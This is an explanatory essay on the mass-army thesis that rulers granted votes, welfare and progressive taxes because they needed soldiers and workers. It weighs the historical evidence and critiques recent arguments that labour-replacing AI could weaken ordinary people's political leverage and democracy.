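# The mass-army thesis and the argument that AI will erode ordinary people's political leverage

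## What does the mass-army thesis say, and why would rulers trade votes for soldiers?

The mass-army thesis, from historical sociology and political economy, holds that rights and welfare spread to ordinary people because states needed many of them to fight and work. A mass army draws on a large part of the population, usually by conscription. The modern mass army dates from 1793, when revolutionary France, with a war going badly, called up its citizens in the *levée en masse*. Several other European states copied the method during the Napoleonic Wars. The thesis has mostly been used to explain the past, but since 2025 writers on AI have applied it to the future. They argue that if AI and robots come to do most work, including soldiering, more cheaply than people, states may lose their reason for making concessions.

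The thesis rests on leverage, here meaning the ability to win concessions from rulers by withholding something they need or threatening to harm them. States at war need people as soldiers and as workers. A soldier who sees nothing in the war for himself can desert or, more often, do as little as he can get away with. Workers make the shells, grow the food and pay the taxes that buy both, and they can strike. A big industrial war increases the leverage of both groups, but one group can have leverage without the other. A country with a small professional army may still depend on taxes from millions of employees.

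### Andreski and the military participation ratio

Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born sociologist and former army officer, gave the thesis its classic form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog essay on the book, reports that he accepted that economic inequality matters but thought economic power derives from other kinds of power. The only kind he thought irreducible was "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence". Whoever controls armed force therefore tends to end up at the top of society, whether that is the generals, an aristocracy, or the moneyed interests that pay for the army.

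If rank follows control of violence, it matters how many people share that control. Andreski measures this with the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state puts to military use. A country of 10 million people with 50,000 professional soldiers would have a ratio of 0.5 per cent. With an army of a million conscripts, its ratio would be 10 per cent. When the ratio is low, a small armed group can subdue everyone else and keep most of what they produce. Differences in rank tend to shrink as the ratio rises, because more of the people at the bottom of society have weapons.

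*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) reports that Britain mobilised 6.2 million men, or 13 per cent of its population, during the First World War (1914 to 1918), while Germany and France each drafted roughly 20 per cent. These are totals over four years, so they overstate how many men were under arms on any one day. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) gives yearly figures from 1816 to 2022, but it counts only military personnel and so excludes the arms workers whom a broad reading of "military use" would include.

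The mass-army thesis is about how many people rulers depend on, whatever the recruiting law. A state can have a draft on the books and call up very few people, so conscription does not guarantee a high ratio. Margulies (2024) makes a similar distinction, arguing that drafts vary too much in purpose and enforcement for conscription alone to make leaders more cautious about war, and that the size of the military relative to society is more likely to restrain them.

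Andreski used two further variables, subordination (how far soldiers obey a chain of command) and cohesion (how far the armed force holds together). Both affect how much leverage a high ratio gives ordinary soldiers. A tribesman who brings his own spear and can walk home has considerable say in how his chief behaves. A conscript has much less say over his rulers, even in an army of millions, if he gets his rifle from a depot and serves under close discipline among comrades who will fire on a crowd when ordered.

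Later uses of Andreski tend to simplify his argument. His main claim is about how steep social inequality is, in wealth, status and political rights together. It is not a theory of the franchise, the legal right to vote. According to Ticchi and Vindigni, one of the cases he discussed was China in the Warring States period (480 to 221 BC), when a move towards mass armies brought wider rights. Any rights that peasant soldiers gained did not include the vote, because no Chinese state of that era held elections.

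Andreski did not think that mass mobilisation guaranteed a freer society. *Liberty and Power* reports that he saw armies moving towards broad mobilisation combined with high subordination and high cohesion, and that he expected larger, more centralised states and more stratification as a result. He thought that better transport and communications, and the growing superiority of organised forces over unarmed civilians, were making it fairly easy to keep a population down. He also doubted that the United States would hold to its liberal traditions if it came to dominate the world. On his account, then, a mass army can serve a despot who commands it tightly enough.

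### Weber, Hintze and Orwell

In 1954, Andreski drew on an earlier claim by the German sociologist Max Weber: "The basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character." In the passage, which Ticchi and Vindigni use as their epigraph, Weber reasoned that disciplined infantry needed men from outside the nobility. The community had to arm these men to get their cooperation, and they gained political power along with the arms. The standard example is Athens, which widened citizenship in the sixth and fifth centuries BC as it came to need more men for its infantry and fleet. Andreski made Weber's sequence of need, arms and power measurable, though "everywhere" and "purely" are hard to defend.

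The German historian Otto Hintze also studied this connection, focusing on the state. His lecture *Staatsverfassung und Heeresverfassung*, roughly "the constitution of the state and the constitution of the army" (available in Spanish as Hintze 2007), ties a country's form of government to the way it organises for war. Hintze is a forerunner of the mass-army thesis, but Ticchi and Vindigni place him among scholars who used war to explain changes other than democratisation, such as the growth of the state's capacity to tax and administer, which does not necessarily make a state more democratic.

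In "You and the Atom Bomb", an essay published in *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make generally tend towards despotism, whereas when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the musket, which almost anyone could make. The breech-loading rifle was more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle. Every advance since the rifle, he argued, had favoured the state over the individual, and the atomic bomb might complete the process by "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to ...".

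Orwell's common people win concessions because they can fight their rulers, whereas Andreski's win them because their rulers need them to fight somebody else. The two accounts have opposite implications for the Second World War. The age of tanks and bombers should have been bad for ordinary people by Orwell's rule but good for them by the participation ratio, since the war called up soldiers and civilians on an even larger scale than the First World War. Costly weapons take away people's power to revolt, but if building and crewing them still takes millions of people, those people have leverage because they can refuse to do the work.

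### Why a promise is not enough

This argument doesn't explain why rulers would keep their promises. A ruler needs soldiers during the war, but rights, votes and pensions cost the ruler money for decades, so the ruler could promise everything in wartime and take it back afterwards. The argument also doesn't explain why a ruling class would reward troops with votes, which reduce its power, rather than with cash. The economists Ticchi and Vindigni complain that earlier scholars, including Weber and Andreski, never spelled out a mechanism that would explain these choices. Their paper supplies one by modelling a game between an elite and its citizens.

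In the model, the elite is a high-income minority that initially holds all political power. The citizens are the poorer majority, and all of them serve in wartime. The country wins a war if enough citizens fight hard and loses otherwise. After a defeat, the enemy permanently takes a fixed share of everyone's income, and the size of that share represents the external threat.

Fighting hard is costly to the soldier, and his officers see only part of what he does. Nor does the prospect of defeat move him much, because one man's effort will not decide the war. He needs a reward that he stands to lose. In the model the reward is a share in public benefits paid for by taxes, and the state permanently cuts off anyone whom it catches shirking. The soldier's choice comes down to an inequality:

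δ × p × (V − V₀) ≥ c

Here c is what he loses by fighting hard, p is the chance that the state catches him if he shirks, V − V₀ is the value of the future benefits he would then lose, and δ discounts that value because it lies in the future. Suppose, for example, that he loses 4 by fighting hard, that the state catches one shirker in four, and that the benefits are worth 20 after discounting. He would lose 5 on average by shirking, which is more than 4, so he fights hard. Now suppose he expects the elite to cancel the benefits after a few years, so that he will receive only 8 of the 20. He would then lose only 2 on average by shirking, so he shirks.

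The outcome therefore depends on whether the citizen believes the promise, and he has good reason not to. This is a commitment problem, because nobody believes a ruler's promise if the ruler would gain by breaking it later. Whether the ruler would gain depends on the risk of another war, since the citizens' only sanction is to refuse to fight next time. The model's results depend mostly on a distinction between two kinds of peace. Just after a war, peace is shaky and a new conflict is fairly likely. If none comes, the country passes into settled peace, where war is less likely and the citizens' threat is much weaker. The elite will then be tempted to break the promise.

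Another invented example shows the consequence, with the paper's endless series of periods simplified to single totals. Suppose the reward costs the elite a total of 10, whether it pays benefits itself or lets a voting majority do so, and defeat would lose it 50. Soon after a war, the chance of another is 40 per cent, so the expected loss from cheating the soldiers is 20. That is more than the reward costs, so the elite keeps its word. In settled peace, the chance of war falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 2.5, so the elite cancels the benefits. The soldiers can foresee this, so a promise of benefits alone will not get them to fight.

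A promise of the vote is different because the elite has to honour it only once, when it has most to fear. In the shaky years after the war, the elite loses 10 by granting the vote and 20 by refusing, so it grants the vote. Once peace has settled, the elite would like to end the benefits, but the citizens are the majority and vote to give themselves those benefits. On this account, the franchise commits the rulers to providing benefits after the danger has passed, and they accept that commitment because the army will not fight otherwise.

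The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had already used similar logic to explain why elites give up power when they fear revolution. In Ticchi and Vindigni's account, the elite fears that its own resentful soldiers will lose to a foreign enemy, so it has a reason to give up power even if no citizens riot.

### Why moderate danger favours the vote

The model's least obvious result is that more danger does not always lead to more democracy. The table uses the invented figures above and changes only how much the elite would lose from a defeat.

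| Cost of defeat | Expected cost of cheating soon after a war (40% risk) | Expected cost of cheating in settled peace (5% risk) | Outcome when the reward costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | No concession; the elite accepts defeat |
| 50 | 20 | 2.5 | The elite promises the vote and grants it after the war |
| 400 | 160 | 20 | The elite pays benefits and keeps power |

When defeat would bring only small losses, the elite prefers losing to paying soldiers enough to fight. When defeat would be ruinous, even a 5 per cent risk of it is enough to make the elite keep its promises through a long peace. Soldiers can then trust a promise of benefits, so the elite has no need to give up power. The elite prefers this because it can limit benefits to the least that soldiers will fight for, while a voting majority would set taxes as high as they can usefully go. The elite has reason to offer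 the vote instead of money only when the losses from defeat fall in a middle range, which runs from 25 to 200 with these figures.

Just below that level, the country loses a war that both sides would have made sacrifices to win. If the elite would lose 15 in a defeat, it would gladly give up 10 by granting the vote in return for victory. But the model does not allow the constitution to change during a war. Once the war is over, the elite expects to lose only 6 by refusing, and the soldiers know that it would refuse.

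The middle range exists only under certain conditions. If soldiers lose little by fighting, a small reward is enough to make them fight, and the elite can credibly promise a small reward at lower levels of danger than it can promise the vote, so democracy never arises. Democracy also has no purpose if peace is equally risky at all times because, as Ticchi and Vindigni point out, an elite that could be trusted to grant the vote could then also be trusted to pay the money.

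Prussia, and later Germany, is the paper's case of very high danger. It had few natural frontiers and possible enemies on several sides, and after Napoleon beat its army at Jena in 1806, it abolished serfdom and built a conscript army. Andreski had described these reforms as perhaps the most deliberate attempt to win the loyalty of the lower classes by giving them rights. In the 1880s Bismarck added compulsory sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but real power stayed with a Prussian elite protected by a three-tier voting system. Britain and the United States, with water around them, are the paper's examples of moderate danger, and Latin America, where wars were limited, is its example of low danger. The sociologist Miguel Centeno wrote that Latin American states "did not need the population, as soldiers or even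 as future workers".

These placements fit a little too easily. Nobody has measured the danger each elite faced or checked it against the thresholds, so one can always place a country on the scale by working backwards from what happened to it. France is the hard case. It shared a land border with Germany and had just lost a war to it, which looks like severe danger, yet in the 1870s it returned to mass conscription and adopted the democratic constitution of the Third Republic at about the same time. The model can explain this by assuming that French soldiers were harder to motivate, but similar assumptions could make it fit almost any outcome.

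The model's account of soldiers' motives is also open to question. It assumes that a soldier fights for benefits and that the only penalty for shirking is losing them. Real armies have shot deserters, and real soldiers have fought out of patriotism or for the men next to them. Harsher punishment and these other motives both reduce the benefits an elite must offer. Better surveillance does too, because it raises p in the inequality above. This fits Andreski's point about subordination, since soldiers can demand less for their effort when officers can watch and punish them more closely. However, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that soldiers of democracies show more leadership and initiative in battle, even after allowing for economic development. That is consistent with the idea that soldiers fight better when they have a stake in the state, though it does not show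 that the stake has to be fiscal.

Two limits restrict how far Ticchi and Vindigni's model can be extended. First, it assumes that democracy is permanent. An elite that grants the vote cannot regain power, by a coup or otherwise, so the model can explain why rulers would give up power but not whether they could recover it once they no longer needed soldiers. Second, it formalises only the exchange of votes for soldiers' service. Ticchi and Vindigni say that "military effort" should include the work of women who replaced conscripts in the factories, and they interpret votes for women as a return for that work. But the citizens in the model earn and pay tax whatever happens, and they cannot strike.

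The theory applies only to mass armies. Rulers who rely on a professional force of volunteers have no reason to bargain with the population at large, however many wars they fight. The political scientist Brian Downing argued that constant warfare in early modern Europe wiped out the continent's medieval representative assemblies, which seems to contradict the theory. Ticchi and Vindigni respond that the theory doesn't cover those wars, because professional soldiers fought them.

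## Did the need for soldiers and workers win people the vote and the welfare state?

If rulers widened the franchise because they needed men to fight, countries that drafted their men should have widened it more readily than countries that hired volunteers. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using records of conscription, war and voting rights that begin in 1817. They proposed two reasons why conscription might widen the franchise. Men may accept a draft as legitimate only if they have the same political rights as everyone else, so a government that drafts them has to give them the vote. Or the government may fear a conscript army, because it brings together large numbers of armed men who could revolt.

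The two explanations lead to different predictions. If fairness matters most, the vote should come while men are risking their lives, and other democratic reforms need not come with it. If fear matters most, reforms of every kind should cluster just after a war, when soldiers no longer have a foreign enemy to fight but have not yet gone home.

Ingesson and colleagues recorded, for each country and year, whether the army relied on conscripts, whether the country was in a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months, and whether the government gave the vote to poorer men. They left out years in which all men could already vote. In the remaining 1,371 country-years, governments extended the vote 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. The table gives the estimated chance of an extension in a given year, adjusted for national income, economic growth, urbanisation,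 land ownership and reliance on oil and minerals.

| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the 11.9 per cent figure differs reliably from the others. Over a four-year war, it would add up to a chance of about 40 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a country without conscription. The result also held in comparisons of each country only with itself over time.

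The effect was limited to the vote. Countries with conscription were no more likely than others to move from authoritarian rule to democracy, which here means fair elections and a government that answers to voters or their representatives. Conscription also did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina drafted men for most of the twentieth century and still had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts can rarely coordinate a refusal to take part, and an army that constantly trains new recruits depends heavily on its professional officers.

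The study covers only forty-seven extensions, some of them in wartime, so its estimate depends heavily on a few reforms. It also records conscription only as present or absent, which is very different from Andreski's ratio. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, came closer to that ratio by using the size of the military, and found that "it never matters". He also tested the military's growth over the following year, in case rulers extended the vote before calling men up, and that made no difference either. He found no clear difference between wartime and periods that were neither just before nor just after a war. Cuts in the voting age, however, were less likely before wars and much more likely after them.

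Both results can be true, because Przeworski looked at war and army size, whereas the effect that Ingesson and colleagues found appears only when a country drafts men and sends them to fight. The number of men in uniform seems to matter less than whether the state is forcing them to risk death. That favours an explanation based on compensation for danger over Andreski's view that the number of participants was what counted.

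### Fear of revolution and quarrels within the elite

Economists have more often explained the spread of the vote by fear of revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites gave up power when they faced serious unrest that they expected to pass, because the poor would not trust a promise of money made under temporary pressure. Their main case is Britain. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the reform that became the 1832 act, he said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park.

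Quotations like these are hard to weigh because reformers had reason to frighten their opponents. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) instead measures fear of revolution by counting revolutionary events abroad between 1820 and 1938, on the reasoning that a revolution in one country alarms rulers in others and encourages their opponents. In 12 Western European countries, one more event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It was also associated with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform that year, which would turn a 4 per cent chance into one of just under 7 per cent.

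The weakness of this measure is that a revolution in Paris counts for every other country in the same year. The count therefore comes close to marking years such as 1830 and 1848, when liberal ideas and economic trouble were also spreading. Aidt and Jensen answer that the effect was stronger in countries nearer to the revolution, which a general change of mood would not explain so well. The effect also barely changed when they dropped the years after 1913, so the First World War does not account for it.

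They do find some role for war. In their analyses, being at war raised the share of men who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on when reforms happened. Przeworski's worldwide data also support the revolution explanation, and he concludes that the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions".

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, doubt that the British elite had to be frightened into extending the vote. When few people can vote, a politician can win by handing out jobs and favours to the voters who might switch sides, and the rest of the elite gets little. When many people can vote, favours become too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things that benefit everyone, such as sewers and clean water. A majority of the elite could therefore gain from a larger electorate. Britain's growing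 cities badly needed those services. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832.

British spending moved in the direction one would expect from this account. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, while welfare spending fell from a peak of 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. The fall in welfare spending is a problem for the view, shared by Ticchi and Vindigni and by Acemoglu and Robinson, that the elite extended the vote as a way of promising the poor money. But Przeworski points out that later spending is weak evidence of what reformers wanted. Lizzeri and Persico present their account as a complement to explanations based on fear of revolution.

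Britain had no conscription when it extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and Ticchi and Vindigni accept that those reforms had other causes. In *Democracy and International Conflict*, Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016) try to explain them by war anyway. They argue that poorer voters will support a bigger navy because an extra warship costs them less in tax than it costs the rich. By giving them the vote, a rich elite can commit the country to outspending its rivals, who may then spend less themselves. They quote Benjamin Disraeli, who had steered the 1867 act through Parliament, claiming in 1872 that the working classes were proud to belong to "an Imperial country". But Disraeli was speaking five years after the act, to a party audience. Even if he was sincere, working men would have gained the vote because the elite liked their opinions, and not through leverage, since they had nothing to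 withhold.

### Strikes

Workers can have leverage without a war, and Belgium in 1893 is the clearest case. Only about 137,000 men could vote in national elections. When parliament rejected universal male suffrage in April, the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike, and some 200,000 people stopped work. Troops and civic guards killed more than a dozen of them. Within a week parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, increasing the electorate about tenfold. The concession was partial, because men with property or education got one or two extra votes.

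Belgium was at peace, and its army chose recruits by lottery and let richer men pay for substitutes, so the strikers won as workers rather than as soldiers. But a second general strike, called in 1902 to end the extra votes, failed. Belgian men got equal votes only in 1919, after the First World War.

Finland went further with even less military bargaining power. The Russian Empire, which ruled Finland, had disbanded the separate Finnish army a few years before the revolution of 1905. During that revolution a general strike shut Finland down, and in 1906 Finnish men and women gained universal suffrage. Because the strike coincided with the revolution, it is hard to say how much the strike achieved alone. It is also hard to isolate the effect of strikes statistically. An earlier study by Wonik Kim linked strikes to franchise reform in 12 Western European countries between 1880 and the Second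 World War, but Aidt and Jensen report that the link does not hold after accounting for fixed differences between countries or for shocks common to all of them.

### Four neutral countries

Ticchi and Vindigni begin their argument with a list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the two world wars. Four of those countries were neutral in the First World War, and some of the listed dates are wrong.

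| Country | Date in Ticchi and Vindigni | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1915 | All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913 |
| Denmark | 1915 | Most men over 30 could vote from 1849; women and servants gained the vote in 1915 |
| Netherlands | 1917 for men, 1919 for all | These dates are right |
| Sweden | 1918 | Most men could vote for the lower house from 1909; parties agreed on universal suffrage in 1918, and women first voted in 1921 |

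Norway does not belong on the list. Ticchi and Vindigni themselves quote the scholar Sandra Halperin, who says that Norway had universal and equal suffrage on the eve of the war. Denmark's place is doubtful because its government had introduced the constitutional bill in 1912.

A defender of the thesis can reply that neutral countries needed soldiers too. The Netherlands called up about 200,000 men in August 1914 and kept a large force under arms for four years. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite responds to the risk of war, and the Netherlands, a small country next to Germany, faced a real risk. But the Dutch government had already intended to widen the vote when it took office in 1913, and it passed the reform by offering the religious parties equal state funding for their schools.

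Fear of revolution fits Sweden better than the mass-army thesis does. Conservatives in the upper house had blocked full democracy, but they gave way in November 1918, as revolution spread through Germany and Swedish workers protested. Acemoglu and Robinson quote a historian who wrote that democracy triumphed there "without a revolution—but not without the threat of a revolution". Denmark fits neither account, because its government proposed the reform before the war and completed it before the Russian revolution of 1917.

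### Prussia's conscripts

Prussia had drafted its men since 1814, yet from 1849 until 1918 it elected its parliament by a three-class franchise. Officials ranked voters by the tax they paid and divided them into three classes, each paying a third of the total and choosing a third of the electors. By the early twentieth century the poorest class contained about four-fifths of the voters.

Ticchi and Vindigni reply that Prussia was in enough danger for a promise of welfare to suffice. But the economic historian Peter Lindert found that Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little, a point Przeworski raises against Acemoglu and Robinson's use of the German case. If so, conscripts gained little money or power. Germany's national parliament is a better case for the thesis, since Bismarck gave all men the vote for it, first in the North German Confederation in 1867, just after a war fought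 with conscripts.

The First World War strained the Prussian bargain. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned that Germany could not keep fighting without electoral reform, and at Easter 1917 the Kaiser promised to end the three-class system after the war. This promise closely resembles the one in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. But in May 1918, with the army still fighting, the Prussian lower house voted against equal suffrage, which came only with defeat and revolution that November. The May vote makes it hard to believe Ticchi and Vindigni's suggestion that a victorious Germany might have kept the promise.

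### Black soldiers in the United States

About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the American Civil War. Republicans argued that these men had earned the vote, and General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying the vote because of race.

Southern states then took the vote back, first by violence and later also by poll taxes and literacy tests. A Scholars Strategy Network brief on the historian Alexander Keyssar's work describes the movement for Black suffrage as having "suffered huge reversals". About 370,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, but most of those who returned to the South still could not vote.

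Defenders of the thesis point to the Supreme Court's 1944 decision to strike down the whites-only primary elections that had shut Black voters out of Southern politics. Arthur Krock, who covered the court for the *New York Times*, attributed the decision to the common sacrifices of the war. Even so, most Black Southerners had to wait to be able to vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which followed years of mass protest.

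This history supports the idea that people gain political leverage when politicians need them, but it undermines the claim that the vote makes a wartime bargain permanent. Northern politicians needed Black soldiers in the 1860s and Black voters for some years afterwards. When they no longer needed either, they stopped enforcing Black men's right to vote. The vote protects people only if they can use it to stop others from taking it away, and a minority facing a hostile state government could not do that.

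### Women and war work

Britain's 1918 act, which raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million, is the strongest single case for a bargain with soldiers. Before it, more than a third of British men lacked the vote, and many who had it were about to lose it because they no longer lived at home. Parliament gave all men the vote at 21 and let men who had served in the war vote at 19. It also took the vote from most conscientious objectors for five years. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, later wrote that conscription had made the country see how unjust it was to make millions of men risk their lives for a policy they had no share in.

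The link between war work and the vote looks much weaker for women. War work may have helped women win the vote, but it did not decide which women got it. The 1918 act enfranchised only women over 30 who met a property qualification, directly or through a husband. Many of the women who had filled shells were in their twenties and could not vote until 1928. The usual explanation is that Parliament would not accept an electorate with more women than men, which equal terms would have produced because so many men had died.

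France is a harder case for the thesis, because French women also did war work on a huge scale but did not vote in a national election until 1945. The lower house voted to enfranchise them in 1919, but the Senate blocked the bill, partly because anticlerical senators feared that women would vote with the Church. This fits Teele's (2020) explanation in *Women & the Vote* that, where women gained the vote separately from men, their success depended on whether politicians under competitive pressure expected women to support their party.

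Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and reforms that enfranchised women alone, in war or peace. They found this reassuring, since almost no country drafted women. But it is also some evidence against the broader claim that women won the vote by replacing drafted men in the factories, which should have produced a link in wartime. The test leaves out reforms that enfranchised poorer men and women together, such as Britain's in 1918, because it counted them as extensions for men.

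Sometimes politicians used women's votes to get soldiers. In 1917, facing an election over conscription, Canada's government gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21, and to the wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers serving overseas. It also took the vote from many citizens born in enemy countries. The government won, and conscription went ahead. The need for soldiers plainly drove these changes, but the government was choosing likely supporters at least as much as it was rewarding people who could refuse to help.

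### War and the welfare state

The best-known argument that total war produced the welfare state comes from Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy. In *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), his official history of civilian services in the Second World War, he argued that bombing and the evacuation of city children had shown poverty to people who had never seen it, and had persuaded the government to help everyone instead of only the destitute. School meals, for example, rose from about 130,000 a day in 1940 to about 1.65 million in 1945. In a later essay, "War and Social Policy", Titmuss drew on Andreski to argue that the more a war depends on the cooperation of the masses, the more social policy has to serve them.

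The historian Jose Harris, William Beveridge's biographer, thought Titmuss had made too much of wartime solidarity. Government papers later opened to historians showed a good deal of official resistance to reform, especially from the Treasury. Beveridge's 1942 report laid out Britain's post-war system of social insurance, but many of its ideas went back well before the war. Britain had introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911, when it had a volunteer army.

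Comparison with other countries weakens the claim further. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the world's most generous welfare states. The United States put about 16 million people in uniform during the Second World War but ended the war without national health insurance. It did create the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes. Mass armies seem to lead more reliably to benefits for soldiers than to benefits for everyone.

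America's Civil War pensions show that such benefits can outlast the need for soldiers. The political scientist Theda Skocpol found that by 1910 the pensions reached more than a quarter of American men aged 65 or over. Congress had made them far more generous in the decades after the war, when the Union no longer needed those men to fight but both parties wanted their votes. As in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the vote helped former soldiers secure benefits after the fighting ended.

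Arthur Marwick, a historian of Britain in the world wars, extended the argument to civilians. In *War and Social Change in the Twentieth Century* (1974), he argued that groups who take part in a war effort tend to gain from it, partly because governments reward them and partly because full employment and new experience strengthen their bargaining position. Penny Summerfield, one of his critics, found that British employers and officials in the Second World War treated women's new jobs as temporary, often paid women less than men and left them most of the domestic work. The wartime labour shortage increased women's leverage, but they lost much of it when the men came home.

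### Taxes on the rich

The evidence on taxation is stronger. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected tax rates for 20 countries over two centuries. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. In France it rose from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1920, under a conservative parliamentary majority. Rates rose much less in countries that did not mobilise for the war.

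Any government at war needs money, but it could raise that money from everyone rather than mainly from the rich. Scheve and Stasavage argue that the draft changed what people thought was fair. The state was taking young men's labour, and sometimes their lives, while the owners of arms factories made money. Campaigners in several countries demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Like the findings on male suffrage, this argument is about compensation, and a government might accept it without fearing that soldiers would stop fighting.

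In an earlier study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000, Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised the tax on large inheritances, but little evidence that extending the vote did. This counts against Ticchi and Vindigni's assumption that poorer voters will tax the rich heavily, at least for inheritance taxes.

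## How is this history used to argue that AI will weaken democracy?

If people won votes and welfare because states needed them, they may lose both once states stop needing them. Writers on AI put this argument in different ways, but most versions rest on three premises:

1. Rulers conceded rights, votes and welfare because they needed large numbers of people to fight, work and pay taxes.
2. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do most work, including military work, more cheaply than people, will remove that need.
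3. Without the need, rulers have less incentive to keep the concessions, so the concessions will weaken over time.

The claim about the past is only partly true, because fear of revolution and party competition also widened the franchise. If governments' need for ordinary people was one cause among several, losing it would weaken democracy without necessarily ending it. The claim about AI is a forecast. The claim about incentives needs separate evidence, because later governments may keep a reform for very different reasons than the ones that led to its adoption.

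### Warnings before 2025

The political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk set out most of the argument in "When the Robots Rise," a 2016 article in *The National Interest*. They wrote that the rich in the United States and Britain began to accept democracy in the late nineteenth century because they needed educated workers and large civilian armies, and because soldiers with no stake in society might stage a coup. Following Acemoglu and Robinson, they assumed that elites weigh what they would lose by tolerating democracy against what they would lose through repression. They argued that automation gives the rich more to lose from democracy, because it widens inequality and so increases demand for redistribution. It also makes repression easier, because drones have no loyalties and a general strike does little harm to an economy run by robots.

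The point about armies does not fit the two countries named, Britain and the United States. Britain had no conscription until 1916, and the US Army had fewer than 30,000 men for most of the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Industrialists' need for educated workers is a more plausible explanation for that period.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the idea to a wider public. In Nextgov's interview *The Post-Human World* (2017), he said that states built mass welfare systems to support strong armies and strong economies, and asked what would happen if a government "loses the motivation to help the masses". He thought Scandinavian countries might keep providing welfare out of tradition, but doubted that Nigeria, South Africa or China would. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he called democracies "blips in history". In his view, people who were vital to the economy but had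 no political power carried out the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, while many who voted for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 still had political power but feared they were losing their economic worth.

In his 2020 slides *Democracy and Robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke also predicted that ordinary people would lose value both as workers and as soldiers. He made one exception, for knowledge workers. A government can seize a mine or a harvest, but it cannot easily force people to do knowledge work well, so it has to reward them. AI that does knowledge work better than people would remove that exception.

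### A state that lives on AI revenue

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (April 2025), builds on the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse growth or government. One explanation is that many of these countries are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tax their people's work very little. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in that position. "Intelligence curse" is their term for the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI produces most wealth.

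Some writers argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax gains from building schools, since better-educated workers earn more and pay more tax, but one funded by taxes on AI companies would not gain in this way. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

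Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one they attribute to oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and its ministries. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long. The commitment problem applies again, because rulers can withdraw their concessions later. The citizens' threat would also weaken over time, since surveillance and autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless.

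The argument involves soldiers mainly through the claim that citizens can remove their leaders because "the leaders cannot have an economy or a military without the people". But almost every state in history has depended on its people in this way, including those that gave them no rights. Tsarist Russia relied on serfs for both its harvests and its army, yet the serfs had little leverage because those who refused to work or serve faced flogging or exile.

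Drago and Laine take an older example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that competition pushes states towards whatever social structure the technology of the time makes strongest. In Drago and Laine's retelling, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. In Andreski's terms, iron raised the military participation ratio, and AI could lower it again by letting a few people field the strongest army.

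The metal used for weapons does not closely predict how widely political power was shared. The historian Robert Drews argued that foot soldiers were already defeating chariot armies around 1200 BC, before iron weapons were common. Qin, the state that unified China in 221 BC, equipped its mass armies largely with bronze. Assyria had iron weapons and large infantry forces but remained a despotism. These cases are compatible with Andreski's theory, since he thought that discipline and command also determined how much soldiers gained, but they are evidence against the simpler claim that cheap weapons lead to shared power.

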